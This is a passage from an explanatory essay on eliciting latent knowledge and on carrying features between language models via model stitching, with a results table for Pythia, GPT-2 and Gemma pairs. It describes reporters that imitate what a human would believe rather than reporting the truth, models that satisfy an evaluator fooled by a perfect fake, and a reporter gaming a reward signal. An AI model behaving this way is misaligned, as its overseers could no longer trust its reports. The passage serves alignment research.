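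A more radical remedy is to search for the change to people's own model that would most improve its predictions. In the worst case, searching for better predictions alone would eliminate the category people cared about, because the best model has nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". Someone who adopted it could predict what the camera would show but could no longer say whether the diamond was safe.

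Developers could also penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator must contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator needs only definitions of a few concepts. But those definitions get longer as the predictor's model gets finer. Suppose the human simulator takes 1,000 units to describe, and the translator takes 200 for each level between everyday objects and the predictor's basic entities. The penalty favours the translator when there are three levels, because it takes 600 units, but favours the human simulator when there are six, because the translator then takes 1,200. A penalty that works for a coarse model can therefore favour the wrong reporter after the model is refined.

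Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising to penalise computing time, because a direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. But this works only if the training questions are hard enough that simulating a person takes a lot of computing time.

Another idea is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how this could fail. A reporter could earn the reward without translating the internal state, by using it as a random number to choose among situations consistent with the footage.

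Researchers could in principle expose a human simulator by changing the predictor's record of the diamond's position while keeping the predicted footage the same. A direct translator would change its answer, but a human simulator would not. However, the researchers would first have to find that record, which is much of what they wanted the reporter to do.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under several levels of oversight quality and telling it which level applies. After training, developers ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The proposal builds on earlier evidence that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that their internal activity contains some information about truth. It might work if the model learns that better evaluators come closer to the truth. But the model could instead learn to satisfy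 a very careful person who is still fooled by a perfect fake. If no real evaluator could detect the fake, their labels would not show which of these the model had learned.

### Carrying features from one model to another

Researchers can also map one network directly onto another, as an agent would have to do when it replaced its old model. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, did this for three pairs of language models, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They fitted an affine map, the kind that Dingeto used to repair probes, from the smaller model's internal activity on a text to the larger model's activity on the same text, and a second map in the other direction. Training minimised the error of both maps and of the round trips between the models. De Blanc's method also fits maps both ways,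 but it compares the models' predictions instead of their activity on shared inputs.

To test the maps, the researchers started a computation in one model, translated its internal activity and finished the computation in the second. The table shows how much this increased the error in predicting the next piece of text, compared with running the second model alone.

| Models | Small to large | Large to small | Small to large and back | Large to small and back |
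|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 27% | 17% | under 1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 11% | 9.1% | under 1% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 39% | 8.3% | under 1% | 13% |

Chen and colleagues consider these results close to the models' normal performance. That seems generous for the Gemma pair, because going from small to large gave a prediction error of 3.28, compared with 2.52 for the small model alone.

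The round-trip results are more encouraging for keeping categories. Activity from a small model was almost unchanged after conversion into the larger model and back. More was lost when the activity started in the larger model, especially for Gemma. The larger model has more dimensions, so it has room for the smaller model's features, but the smaller model can't represent everything in the larger one. De Blanc's agent had the same problem when it used four squares to represent five.

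Probes also transferred well. One trained on the smaller Pythia model was about as accurate on the larger model's translated activity as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activity to change its behaviour, gave mixed results. One set was meant to make the Gemma models respond in another language without being asked to. After transfer, these vectors worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with a tendency towards better results for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

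To see which categories were lost, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They had a language model rewrite sentences with new content but the same structure. They counted a feature as structural if it was active in every version, and as semantic otherwise. For example, a feature for the last comma in a list is structural, and one for food is semantic.

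Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mostly for increasingly specific meanings. This would resemble splitting, though the test measured only correlations. A failed transfer also doesn't prove that the larger model eliminated a concept, since it might represent the same concept in a way that the affine map can't capture.

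A feature's effects can also change when it transfers. One feature in GPT-2 small switches off part of the model's attention mechanism, which controls how much the model uses earlier words. In GPT-2 medium, the feature still does this but also helps switch attention on, which the researchers found somewhat mysterious. An agent that checked only the old role would wrongly conclude that its category had not changed.

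Starting from the transferred features reduced the computation needed to train an accurate new autoencoder for the larger Pythia model by about 30% to 50%, even after counting the computation used to fit the maps. Many of the features must therefore have transferred usefully.

### How these tests differ from new physics

The two models in each pair had learned from the same kind of text and divided it into the same units. The larger model had more capacity, but its training had included nothing comparable to the experiments that revealed isotopes. A successful transfer therefore shows that two models have similar categories for familiar data, but it gives little information about whether a category would survive evidence that contradicted part of the old model.

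Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and change every variable in a neural network exactly, which isn't possible with the weather, a brain or an economy. Chemists also lacked this advantage. An agent could use it when revising its own model only if it kept a working copy of the old one. It could then run the same imagined experiment in both models and compare the results.

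Christiano and colleagues worry that parts of a network's reasoning may be neither finer nor coarser than human concepts and have no short translation. The best simple map might then carry over most of a category and omit the rest without any sign that it was missing. They worry about this more than about a clean change from one physical theory to another, which they doubt will be the usual problem.

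In a closer test of refinement, researchers would train a network to make diamonds in a simulated world where all carbon seems alike, then give it instruments that distinguish two isotopes. If the network kept using both isotopes, they could swap the isotope information between two runs. A change in its choices would show that it had begun to treat the isotopes differently, even if it still made the same number of diamonds.
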